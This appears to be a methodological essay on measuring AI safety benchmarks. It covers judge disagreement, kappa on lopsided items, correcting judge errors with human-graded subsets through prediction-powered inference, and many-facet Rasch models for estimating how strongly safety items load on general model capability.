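| gpt-oss-20b | 60.9% | 89.2% | 28.3 | 69.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.5% | 74.0% | 42.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 2.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.1% | 99.9% | 6.8 | 71.8 |
| HarmBench-13B | 71.8% | 96.4% | 24.6 | 75.8 |

The difference between the two models on CoSafe ranges from almost nothing to 42.5 points depending on the judge, while on MultiBreak it is large under all six judges. The models differ in safety training rather than general capability, so these differences are not loadings on general capability. But if a weak and a strong model showed the same pattern, CoSafe items could have a high loading under StrongREJECT and a low one under Llama-Guard-3.

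The spread on CoSafe is probably wider than the procedure above would produce, because Llama-Guard-3 and Qwen3Guard are classifiers trained on their developers' own categories of harm, whereas the procedure gives all judges one definition. The size of the true effect also matters. The defended model ranked first or second under each of the five additional judges on all five benchmarks, although some rival methods changed places. Items with very high or very low loadings should likewise survive a change of judge more often than those near the cutoff.

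### Why kappa misleads on lopsided items

Most safety items are lopsided, meaning that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail. Kappa is hard to interpret on such items. Suppose two judges grade 60 responses to one item. Both mark 57 safe, both mark 1 harmful, and they split on the other 2, with each judge calling one of them harmful. They agree on 58 of 60 responses, or 97%. Each judge marks 58 safe and 2 harmful, so the agreement expected by chance is

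$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{58}{60}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{60}\right)^2 = 0.936,$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.967 - 0.936}{1 - 0.936} \approx 0.48 .$$

If the judges had split on 2 responses but agreed that 29 were safe and 29 harmful, kappa would have been 0.93. The lopsided result is also very unstable. If one judge relabels as safe the single response that both marked harmful, raw agreement drops only to 95%, but kappa falls to −0.02. If neither judge marks anything harmful, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

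Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and *AdversaBench* (2026) raises it for judges that check whether an attack succeeded. Raw agreement alone is no better, because a judge that marks everything safe would agree with either of these judges 97% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the table of counts behind any agreement figure. For two judges, the table gives the number of responses both marked safe, the number both marked harmful, and the number in each kind of disagreement. A reader can use these counts to compute agreement separately for each label. In the example, the judges agree on 98% of safe marks and 50% of harmful ones, which describes their agreement better than either 97% or 0.48.

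They also show that several popular statistics (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi, and the Matthews coefficient) are identical when all marks are 0 or 1, so listing them together adds no evidence. Kappa does add information, because it equals phi when both judges mark the same share of responses harmful and is closer to zero when they don't. A gap between the two therefore means one judge is stricter. If human labels are available, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on how common harmful responses are.

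Pooling all items into one kappa hides low agreement on individual items. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, one grading criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and another, which rarely applies, has 0.2. The pooled kappa is about 0.85, while the simple average is 0.55. A screening report should therefore give the distribution of kappa across items.

A single agreement score for all the judges can also mislead, because it can hide one outlier. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two graders. When six judges rated the safety of English responses about violence and similar harms, alpha was 0.60 and raw agreement was 92%. For advice and automated decisions in regulated fields, alpha was −0.04 despite 74% raw agreement. Much of that disagreement may come from one judge, Haiku. If five judges had marked everything safe and the sixth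 had marked four-fifths of it unsafe, the average agreement between pairs would have been 73%, close to the observed 74%. A table showing the agreement between each pair of judges would make such an outlier obvious.

In the earlier six-model example, two new judges agreed equally well with the original one but led to different decisions. Two judges with a low kappa can even lead to the same decision when two with a high kappa do not. Suppose the 60 responses come from 30 weak models, with a capability score of −1, and 30 strong ones, with a score of +1, and the cutoff is 0.30. On the lopsided item, one judge marks two weak models harmful, and the other marks one of those two and one strong model. The loadings are 0.19 and 0, both below the cutoff, so the item stays under either judge despite the kappa of 0.48.

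Suppose one judge marks 15 weak and 25 strong models safe on an item, which gives the item a loading of 0.35. A second judge agrees except on three strong models, which it marks harmful. Most researchers would call the resulting kappa of 0.89 excellent, but the second judge's grades lower the loading to 0.24, which changes the designer's decision.

### Data that may already allow the test

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard may allow a small version of this test without new grading. For four of its five benchmarks, Kaiyom and colleagues scored each response with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and averaged the two scores. A Stanford catalogue called AIMS lists the item-level results. Its entries for *SimpleSafetyTests* (100 blunt requests about severe harms), *HarmBench* (400 items) and *Anthropic Red Team* (995 items) each cover 81 models.

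It is unclear whether the data include each of the two judges' ratings separately. AIMS says the SimpleSafetyTests scores retain "intermediate judge ratings" on a scale from 0 to 1. That could mean one rating from each judge, or only that some scores fall between 0 and 1. One could check the raw run folders on Stanford NLP's public server, but they stop at version 1.7.0, from May 2025. AIMS used version 1.17.0, so the folders may not cover all 81 models.

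A researcher who has only the mean ratings can still run a partial test. If a response's mean is exactly 0 or 1, both judges gave it that rating. For the other responses, the researcher can calculate the highest and lowest loadings that any combination of safe and harmful marks would allow. If both limits for an item fall on the same side of the cutoff, the decision about that item would be the same under either judge.

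The test would be useful but narrow, because it has only two judges, both from 2024, and no variation in wording. AIMS lists SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench as saturated, so scores on many items are probably too lopsided to give informative loadings. A researcher would also need capability scores for the 81 models. HarmBench does offer a convenient third judge, since it released its own Llama-2-13B classifier, which HELM does not use.

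### When judges share a mistake

The main objection to regrading with several judges is that they may all be wrong in the same way. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that on subjective criteria, 42 LLM judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but the judges agreed much less with people.

If judges share a mistake, an item's loading can be stable across them and still be wrong. Suppose half the responses to an item are harmful among both weak and strong models, so its true loading is zero. The harmful content is plain in the weak models' responses, and every judge catches 95% of the harmful ones. It is harder to spot in the strong models' careful prose, and every judge catches only 30%. If the judges make no other errors, they mark 52.5% of the weak models' responses safe and 85% of the strong models', which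 gives an expected loading of 0.35 under each judge. A designer who drops items with loadings above 0.30 would lose a good item, and replacing one of these judges with another would not reveal the error.

Changing the judge can show that a loading is fragile, though it can't prove that a loading is stable. If two configurations apply the same definition to the same responses, at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. When the disagreement moves a loading across the cutoff, the designer knows that the decision depends on the judge, even without knowing which judge is right.

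Using judges from different developers, or mixing general language models with trained classifiers, improves the odds of catching a grading error. How much it helps depends on whether the judges fail on different responses, which cannot be determined from their marks alone.

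## The case for correcting loadings with a human-graded subset

Comparing model judges with one another cannot expose a mistake they all make. On this view, people therefore need to grade a sample of the stored responses. The designer then uses the differences between their grades and the judge's to correct each item's capability loading. Statistical methods for such corrections exist, but nobody appears to have applied them to loadings.

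Cheaper substitutes for human marks are unreliable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that having one judge mark each response several times and taking a vote adds little when the errors are correlated. Correcting for a suspected bias without collecting any labels, such as a judge's preference for long answers, makes results worse when people share the preference. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), human scores for machine-written summaries had a correlation of 0.79 with length. Correcting for length lowered a measure of how well the method recovered the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

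### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most alarming results on shared mistakes. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen-3-32B, using several kinds of attack. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers scored 2,370 themselves and hired labelers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the labelers' assignments, they agreed with the labelers about whether responses were harmful 95% of the time.

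Four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier) had an average accuracy of 53% or 57% on a set of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful by the human scores. The paper gives both figures. Guessing would give 50%. A different threshold would not have helped much. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

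Accuracy was slightly lower on responses from the smaller models. It also depended on the combination of model and attack. On direct requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy varied by type of harm too, and considerably between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers seem to have chosen those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so part of the gain is probably luck.

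For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. The researchers also checked the fourth judge's marks on responses that the other three had all marked wrongly. Judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right on only 17% to 30% of these.

That drop could occur because the judges misgrade the same particular responses, or because they all tend to mark responses in this set harmful. In the second case, the responses that three judges get wrong will nearly all be harmless, and the fourth judge will usually get them wrong too. A judge that correctly marks 80% of harmful responses but only 25% of harmless ones has an overall accuracy of 52.5% on a balanced set. Its accuracy on responses that the other three all got wrong would be about 26% if all four had the same error rates and their errors were otherwise independent. Under either explanation,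 adding another judge of the same kind would do little to correct the marks.

### Why "coin flip" overstates the problem

People did not label a random sample of the responses. A StrongREJECT judge scored every response first, and the researchers passed on only the ones it marked harmful, because most attacks end in a refusal and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or about 22%. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages and gives 78% as the harmful share.)

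Because of this filter, nobody read the responses that StrongREJECT wrongly marked safe, so the audit provides little evidence about missed harm. The filter also removed the plain refusals, which judges usually get right, and left mostly cases that one judge had already got wrong. A judge that closely resembled StrongREJECT would mark nearly everything in the balanced set harmful and so score about 50%, however well it did on ordinary responses. The coin-flip result measures how well the other four judges can pick out StrongREJECT's false alarms, which is much harder than marking a whole benchmark.

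Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, used a design without this filter. They ran two attacks on two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave 2,080 responses. The first author labeled all 1,040 responses from one of the attacks, including those the judges considered safe, and found only 48 harmful. The table shows four of the eight automatic graders they tested, with agreement computed from the paper's counts.

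| Grader | Harmful responses caught, of 48 | Safe responses marked harmful, of 992 | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 96.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 92.3% |

The HarmBench classifier, which did little better than chance in the coin-flip audit, agreed with the annotator on 97.4% of these responses but missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones. Kappa for the eight graders ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI Moderation to 0.81 for a GPT-4o judge with written criteria.

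Shared mistakes were rare in this sample. All eight graders marked 918 responses safe and 10 harmful, and the annotator considered nine of these 928 responses harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed only three harmful responses, so at most three of the nine are among the 918 and at least six are among the 10. The annotator therefore disagreed with at most seven of the 928 unanimous verdicts. This result is more favorable to judges than the coin-flip audit, though it comes from a single annotator and only 48 harmful responses. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one reference point rather than the truth.

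### Drawing the subset

To correct loadings, a designer needs a sample in which every stored response had a known, nonzero chance of selection. One way to get it is to group the responses by item, the tested model's capability band and the judge's verdict, then draw at random within each group and record the selection probabilities. With many items, the designer may have to group by harm category instead of by item.

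The probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose a judge marked 45,000 of 50,000 responses safe and 5,000 harmful, and people grade 600 from each group. Each graded response stands for 75 responses in the first group and 8.33 in the second. People find harm in 12 of the 600 that the judge marked safe and in 420 of the 600 that it marked harmful.

| | Raw counts | Weighted counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the judge caught | 420 | 3,500 |
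| Harm the judge missed | 12 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 80% |
| Specificity | 77% | 97% |

The judge is worse at catching harm and better at recognising safe responses than the raw counts suggest. The weighted sensitivity is still uncertain because it depends on only 12 missed cases. Sampling error in that count alone would allow values from about 69% to 88%.

Researchers often oversample hard cases. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 responses, chosen to include extra cases where automatic judges disagreed. The researchers warn that, because of this selection, the label proportions are not estimates of attack success. Such a sample can still correct a loading if the designer recorded the selection probabilities and sampled from every group.

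Sampling by capability band matters because a judge's error rates can differ between models. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 5 of 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 and 16 of 26 from Llama-3. Fourteen of the 16 missed Llama-3 responses answered requests for misinformation. A subset drawn mostly from Llama-2 would have made the classifier look much more sensitive than it was on Llama-3.

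Graders should not see the tested model's name or the judge's verdict. If they expect stronger models to be safer and give those models the benefit of the doubt, their grades will show a link to capability that isn't in the responses.

Graders also need the same definition of harm as the judge, or the correction will partly replace one definition with another. The labelers in the coin-flip audit counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, as long as the model was trying to comply. Wan and colleagues applied a similar rule to weapons and hacking, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm. The designer should decide in advance how to treat partial compliance. Only 132 of the 240 responses in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* had a clear safe or harmful label after the raters settled their disagreements, so dropping the unclear ones would discard 45% of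 the sample.

### Adding the human-minus-judge difference

The main method for combining the two sets of marks is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists with many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. To estimate an average, they take the mean prediction over all the data and add the mean of measurement minus prediction in the labeled sample. The result is right on average even if the predictions are biased. To test whether more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labeled images with the method and 449 without it. Treating the predictions as measurements gave intervals that missed the true value in every application they tried.

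The same idea works for a loading. Let $h_{mj}$ be the human mark for the response of model $m$ to item $j$, and $x_{mj}$ the judge's mark. If people graded everything, the following would hold exactly:

$$\mathrm{cov}_m(h_{mj}, c_m) = \mathrm{cov}_m(x_{mj}, c_m) + \mathrm{cov}_m(h_{mj}-x_{mj},\, c_m).$$

The designer computes the first term on the right from the judge's marks on all $M$ models. The human-graded subset supplies an estimate of the second:

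$$\hat{D}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m \in S_j} \frac{(c_m-\bar{c})\,(h_{mj}-x_{mj})}{\pi_{mj}},$$

where $S_j$ is the set of models whose responses to item $j$ people graded, and $\pi_{mj}$ is the probability of selecting each response. Dividing the corrected covariance by the standard deviations of the capability scores and the human marks gives the correlation. The designer estimates the second of these from the item's pass rate, corrected in the same way.

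In the invented example from earlier, every judge made the same mistake on the item, catching 95% of the harm from weak models (capability score −1) but only 30% from strong ones (+1).

| | Weak models | Strong models | Covariance with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks safe | 52.5% | 85% | 0.1625 |
| People mark safe | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Human minus judge | −2.5 points | −35 points | −0.1625 |

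Adding the human-minus-judge covariance lowers the loading from 0.35 to zero, so the designer keeps the item. A real human-graded subset would estimate the last row with some error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover linear and logistic regression. For a logistic slope, the human-minus-judge difference must go into the equation that determines the slope, not be added to the slope itself. Their basic method assumes that the labeled sample is random and that the labels were not used to build the predictor. A designer who has used some human marks to improve the judge's instructions therefore needs fresh ones for the correction. The correction also passes on the graders' mistakes, including any tendency to mark too harshly.

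If the judge is poor, its marks can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human marks alone. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts for the quality of the judge's marks by multiplying their contribution by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human marks.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Adding more judge marks reduces the error in the judge's part of the estimate but does nothing for the human-minus-judge difference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this matters when one estimates a model's average score from a random sample of human labels. With unlimited judge marks, the labels are worth at most

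$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge marks. They proved that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the correct marks is no higher than the tested model's own score. In that case the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments with binary marks on the exam MMLU and on a chatbot benchmark, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

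In safety testing, the score is the share of safe responses, which is often very high. The limit therefore applies to a judge with 95% agreement when it grades a model that responds safely 97% of the time. For the pooled responses from Wan and colleagues, the formula gives a maximum factor of 2.7 for Llama Guard 3, 2.0 for refusal matching, 1.8 for the HarmBench classifier and 1.04 for OpenAI Moderation, which would save almost nothing despite its 92.3% agreement.

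Dorner and colleagues also showed that a judge can have a large bias even when its agreement rate is high. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of a model's responses can overstate or understate that model's score by as much as 10 points, and the direction can differ between models. For example, if 75% of the responses to an item are safe for both weak and strong models, a judge with 90% agreement in each group could mark 65% of the weak models' responses safe and 85% of the strong models'. The item's loading would then be 0.23 instead of zero.

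### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the judge errs, whereas *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* models the judge's errors. It jointly estimates the tested model's harmful rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-alarm rate (one minus specificity). The method selects the values that make the observed human and judge marks most probable, while keeping the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate within bounds.

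The bounds come from the human-graded subset. Suppose people grade 20 responses as harmful and 100 as safe, and the judge flags 17 of the harmful ones and 5 of the safe ones. The researchers' default rule, a 75% credible interval, would limit sensitivity to between about 0.72 and 0.91 and the false-alarm rate to between about 0.03 and 0.09. More human labels would narrow both ranges. Without bounds, a small subset can lead to implausible error rates and an erratic estimate of harm.

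On real data, this reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as *PPI++*. Splitting the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates in each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. They come from accepting a little bias in return for less random variation, which is useful mainly for small subsets. If the bounds exclude the true error rates, the bias can remain no matter how many responses the judge grades. When harm is rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most.

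The method estimates one model's harmful rate, so it would have to be adapted for loadings. A designer could group the tested models into capability bands, estimate a safe rate for each item in each band, and recompute the loading. Each band needs its own error rates, because a correction that ignores how judge error varies with capability can be worse than none. In the shared-mistake example, the judges' sensitivity over both bands together is 62.5%. Correcting both bands with that single figure would put the safe rates at 24% for weak models and 76% for strong ones. The loading would rise from 0.35 to 0.52, although the correct loading is zero.

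### What a subset of a given size can settle

For a correlation near zero, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of models with a human mark on the item. The next table shows the uncertainty for an item whose human marks give a loading of 0.35, with a screening cutoff of 0.30. The intervals use Fisher's transformation, a standard method for correlations.

| Human labels on the item | Approximate standard error | 95% interval for a loading of 0.35 |
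|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| 192 | 0.07 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

All three intervals include the cutoff. Distinguishing 0.35 from 0.30 would take more than 1,200 labels on this one item, each for a different model. The largest item-level dataset mentioned earlier covers only 192 models. An item far from the cutoff needs fewer labels, but 12 will rarely be enough. Judge marks help a little. If they double the effective number of human labels from 12 to 24, the standard error falls to about 0.22.

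These figures treat the tested models as a sample from a larger population. If the designer cares only about the models already tested, grading every response to an item determines its loading, apart from the graders' mistakes. Even then, grading only 12 of 60 responses leaves a standard error of about 0.30, so a small subset cannot clear an individual item.

The average shift over many items is much easier to estimate. Suppose people grade 1,200 responses spread at random over 1,000 items and disagree with the judge on 10% of the responses. If about three-quarters of responses are safe, the average difference between human and judge loadings has a standard error of roughly 0.02. A designer could therefore detect a judge that inflates loadings by 0.05 on average, using only 1.2 labels per item. This calculation treats the labels as independent, which is optimistic when many come from the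 same few models or graders.

The judge could raise the loadings of half the items by 0.2 and lower the rest by the same amount, so an average shift near zero would not show that individual loadings are accurate. Breaking the sample down by harm category would reveal some of these errors. With 120 labels in each of ten categories, the designer could estimate each category's average shift to within about 0.13, which is precise enough to find a badly affected category but not to adjust its items one by one.

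A sensible compromise is to spread some of the human labels at random across all the items and use the rest to grade every response to the items closest to the cutoff. With 50 tested models and 40 borderline items, the second part takes 2,000 labels. Adding the 1,200 random labels brings the total to 3,200, compared with 50,000 for the full table. The random labels are still necessary because a shared mistake can put an item's judged loading far from the cutoff, where grading only the borderline items would miss it.

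## The case for estimating human and model graders' errors together

Correcting a model judge with human marks carries the human graders' mistakes into the corrected loadings. Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and surveys, have long faced this problem because examiners often disagree about the same essay. They treat a mark as depending partly on the response and partly on the grader. A benchmark designer can apply the same approach by putting human graders and model judges into one statistical model, which allows for errors by every grader and estimates those errors along with the properties of the items.

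Nobody appears to have used a statistical model that estimates human and model graders' errors together to measure how strongly safety items correlate with general capability. Most of the relevant research concerns news summaries, student essays and school reading tests. The study closest to safety is about hate speech, and its language models graded comments written by people, not responses from other language models.

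### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. A facet is anything that influences a mark, such as the response, the item or the grader. The model describes the odds that grader $g$ gives response $n$ on item $j$ a mark in category $k$ rather than in the next lower category:

$$\log\frac{P_{njg}(k)}{P_{njg}(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_j - \rho_g - \tau_k .$$

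- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response. On a safety benchmark, a higher value means a safer response.
- $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, meaning how hard it is to get a high mark on it.
- $\rho_g$ is the grader's severity. A severe grader marks more responses harmful, whatever the item.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for category $k$, the extra difficulty of moving up to that category from the one below. With only two marks, safe and harmful, there is a single threshold and it can be set to zero.

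Suppose a response has a quality of 2 and its item a difficulty of 0.5. A lenient grader with a severity of −0.5 marks it safe with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. A severe grader with a severity of 1 marks it safe with log-odds of 0.5, or 62% of the time.

The estimated terms are the values that make the observed marks most probable. This method works only if graders mark some of the same items. If one person marks all the chemistry items and another marks all the fraud items, a low pass rate in chemistry could come from hard items or from a severe grader. Model judges can easily mark every stored response, but a designer has to plan the overlap between human graders.

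In most of the studies below, an "item" is a criterion, such as coherence, that graders apply to every response. On a safety benchmark, each response answers only one item, so $\theta_n$ and $\delta_j$ cannot be estimated separately from the marks. This is not a problem here because estimating a loading requires only the difference between them.

### Correcting human severity

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point criteria. When two raters scored the same summary, weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses) was only 0.31 to 0.50, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale.

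Among the language models, T5 had the best raw average. After the correction for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback overtook it. Unusually severe raters had scored one of the two, so its raw average probably understated its quality.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source and describe no step that puts the 19 scales on a common zero, so some of the reordering after correction could come from the fitting. They tried to include the source of the summary as a separate facet but could not estimate that version. They call the results a proof of concept, which seems right.

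### Replacing people with judges on a hate-speech scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether item parameters survive a change of grader. It starts from 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated by answering ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. A Rasch model fitted to these ratings gives each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty.

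Sachdeva and Boudol put the same ten questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human data and estimated only the judges' severities and thresholds, using 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each. All nine judges called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. (The paper calls a grader "severe" if it is slow to do so.) Llama 3.3 did so most readily and GPT-5.4 least. They were 1.09 apart on the log-odds scale, so Llama's odds of choosing the next more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's.

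They then added a term $\mu_{jg}$ for every pair of question and judge, which is zero if the judge scores the question as the judge's general severity predicts. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant at the 10% level, the loosest the paper marks, whereas chance would produce about nine. A joint test of all 90 terms also found strong evidence of real shifts ($\chi^2 = 499.6$ with 90 degrees of freedom).

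All nine judges said yes more readily than predicted when asked whether a comment was hate speech overall, but they were generally slower to agree than predicted on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The paper shows the size of each shift by colour in a heatmap and gives percentages for some of the largest disagreements. For a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language, 65.2% of people and 22.2% of the judges agreed that it was dehumanising. For a comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both groups saw a call for violence, but 75% of people and 11% of the judges saw a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the severe questions more literally.

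They also built a scale from the judges' answers alone, using 5,990 comments. The comments fell in nearly the same order as on the human scale (rank correlation 0.916). The hate speech question became easier relative to the others, and the dehumanisation question became harder. To compare the scales, they shifted one so that the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both. The sizes of the other differences in difficulty therefore depend on assuming that people and judges treat that question alike.

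After a change of grader, a safety benchmark might likewise keep a fairly stable ranking of models while particular items shift noticeably. But these are shifts in difficulty. If a new grader makes an item harder by the same amount for weak and strong models, its pass rate changes but its logistic slope doesn't. The comments came from people, so there was no capability score from which to estimate a slope.

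Another of their results is closer to capability-dependent error. In 82 of the 126 combinations of judge and target group they tested, the judge's severity depended significantly on the group that a comment targeted. For example, all nine judges were more likely than expected to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful. A grader's severity can therefore depend on a property of what it grades, and it could also depend on the capability of the model that wrote the response.

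### Differences between judges and between versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 judges on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the most severe and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Correlation ignores a constant difference in severity, so a designer who compares judges by their correlation with human scores will miss it. In *Judging the Judges*, another study of writing assessment, however, a language model's overall severity matched that of a human expert.

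Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of judges from the same provider, and severity changed in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points. Updating the judge could therefore make a safety item appear to load on general capability when it doesn't. Suppose weak and strong models both respond safely to an item 80% of the time. The old judge graded the older, weaker models and marked 80% of their responses safe, but the updated judge graded the newer, stronger models and marked only 60% safe. The item's estimated loading would then be −0.22 instead of zero.

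The simplest remedy is to regrade all the stored responses with one version. If the old marks must be kept, the designer can treat each version as a separate grader and have both mark some of the same responses. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, although detecting the smallest took about 100.

Adjusting for how severely each grader scores does not make model judges and people agree about individual cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to ratings from eight people and another to ratings from 17 small open language models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. With only the three human experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was 0.69.

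They then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from the fitted model's predictions. The rank correlation between people's and judges' leftover errors was only 0.09, and it was no higher for the experts and larger judges. Noise must explain some of this weak correlation, since each figure averages just a few ratings. But judges also consistently had more trouble than people in rating whether a summary was faithful to its source, and less trouble in rating coherence. Judges could have similar trouble with safety items where the harm depends on whether a claim is true.

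*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check, without people, whether a judge of summaries, dialogue, general responses or images is consistent with itself. The method gives the judge its original prompt and three altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and treats each version as a separate rater. An item response model estimates one quality for each response and lets the versions differ in their thresholds and in how sharply they separate good responses from bad. The judge must pass consistency tests before it is compared with people. This order is sensible, but the estimated quality is whatever the four versions have in common, including any bias the judge has under all of them.

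### Adding capability

To estimate loadings, the model needs one slope for each item and another for each grader. With $x_{mjg}=1$ when grader $g$ marks the response of model $m$ to item $j$ safe, a suitable version is

$$\log\frac{P(x_{mjg}=1)}{P(x_{mjg}=0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j c_m + u_{mj} - \rho_g + \gamma_g c_m .$$

The first three terms describe the response: the item's baseline $\alpha_j$, its capability slope $\beta_j$ multiplied by the capability score $c_m$, and a remainder $u_{mj}$ for whatever else makes this response safer or more harmful than expected. The remainder is assumed to average zero and to be unrelated to capability. The other two terms describe the grader. Severity $\rho_g$ applies to all models equally, while $\gamma_g$ is the grader's own capability slope. If $\gamma_g$ is positive, the grader grades strong models more leniently than weak ones.

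The model includes the remainder because all six judges mark the same response. Without it, the model would treat their marks as six independent pieces of evidence, and the loadings would look more precise than they are.

Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025) built a similar model for school tests in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*. Their model assumes that human scores depend on a student's ability, and that a classifier copies each human score with some chance of error, which can also vary with ability. They tried two classifiers on eight reading questions from PISA 2012, an international test of school students. On seven of the eight questions, the chance that a classifier marked a wrong answer right varied with the student's ability. Separate tests would be needed to show whether the error rates of judges of safety responses also vary with the capability of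 the model being graded.

### Why judges alone cannot fix the loading

In the equation, the two slopes appear only as a sum, $(\beta_j + \gamma_g)\,c_m$. For any constant $k$,

$$(\beta_j + k) + (\gamma_g - k) = \beta_j + \gamma_g .$$

Adding the same amount to every item's slope and subtracting it from every grader's slope therefore doesn't change the predicted probability of any mark. The next table gives two sets of slopes for three invented items and two judges.

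| | Item 11 | Item 12 | Item 13 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Second set | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Judge A's marks on item 11 have a slope of 0.5 under both sets of values (0.5 + 0.0 or 0.1 + 0.4), and the other five combinations of judge and item also match. But a designer who drops items whose own slope is larger than 0.25 in size would drop items 11 and 12 under the first set and only item 13 under the second. More responses or more judges would not show which set is right, because each new judge adds another unknown slope.

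Judges can still show how the items compare. Item 11's slope is 0.2 above item 12's in both sets, and judge B's slope is 0.1 above judge A's. If the equation holds, a designer could rank items by slope using judges alone. To apply a cutoff, the designer would need the slopes' actual values, which requires assuming a value for at least one slope.

Severity has the same problem, since adding a constant to every item's baseline and to every grader's severity also changes nothing. Sunkavalli used human scores to set zero severity. When he measured the judges against their own average instead, their order and the 219-point spread stayed the same. Only claims that a judge was harsher than people depended on the human scores.

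A common way to settle such a choice is to make the estimates average zero, as Cong and colleagues did for severity within each group of graders. For capability slopes, this would assume that the graders' biases cancel out, which fails when judges share a mistake. In the earlier example of a shared mistake, the item has no true link to capability, but the judges mark 52.5% of weak models' responses and 85% of strong models' responses as safe, which gives the item a slope of 0.82.

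| Assumption | Item's slope | Each judge's slope | Person's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges, slopes average zero | 0.82 | 0 | no person included |
| Four judges and one accurate person, slopes average zero | 0.65 | 0.16 | −0.65 |
| Four judges and one accurate person, person's slope fixed at zero | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

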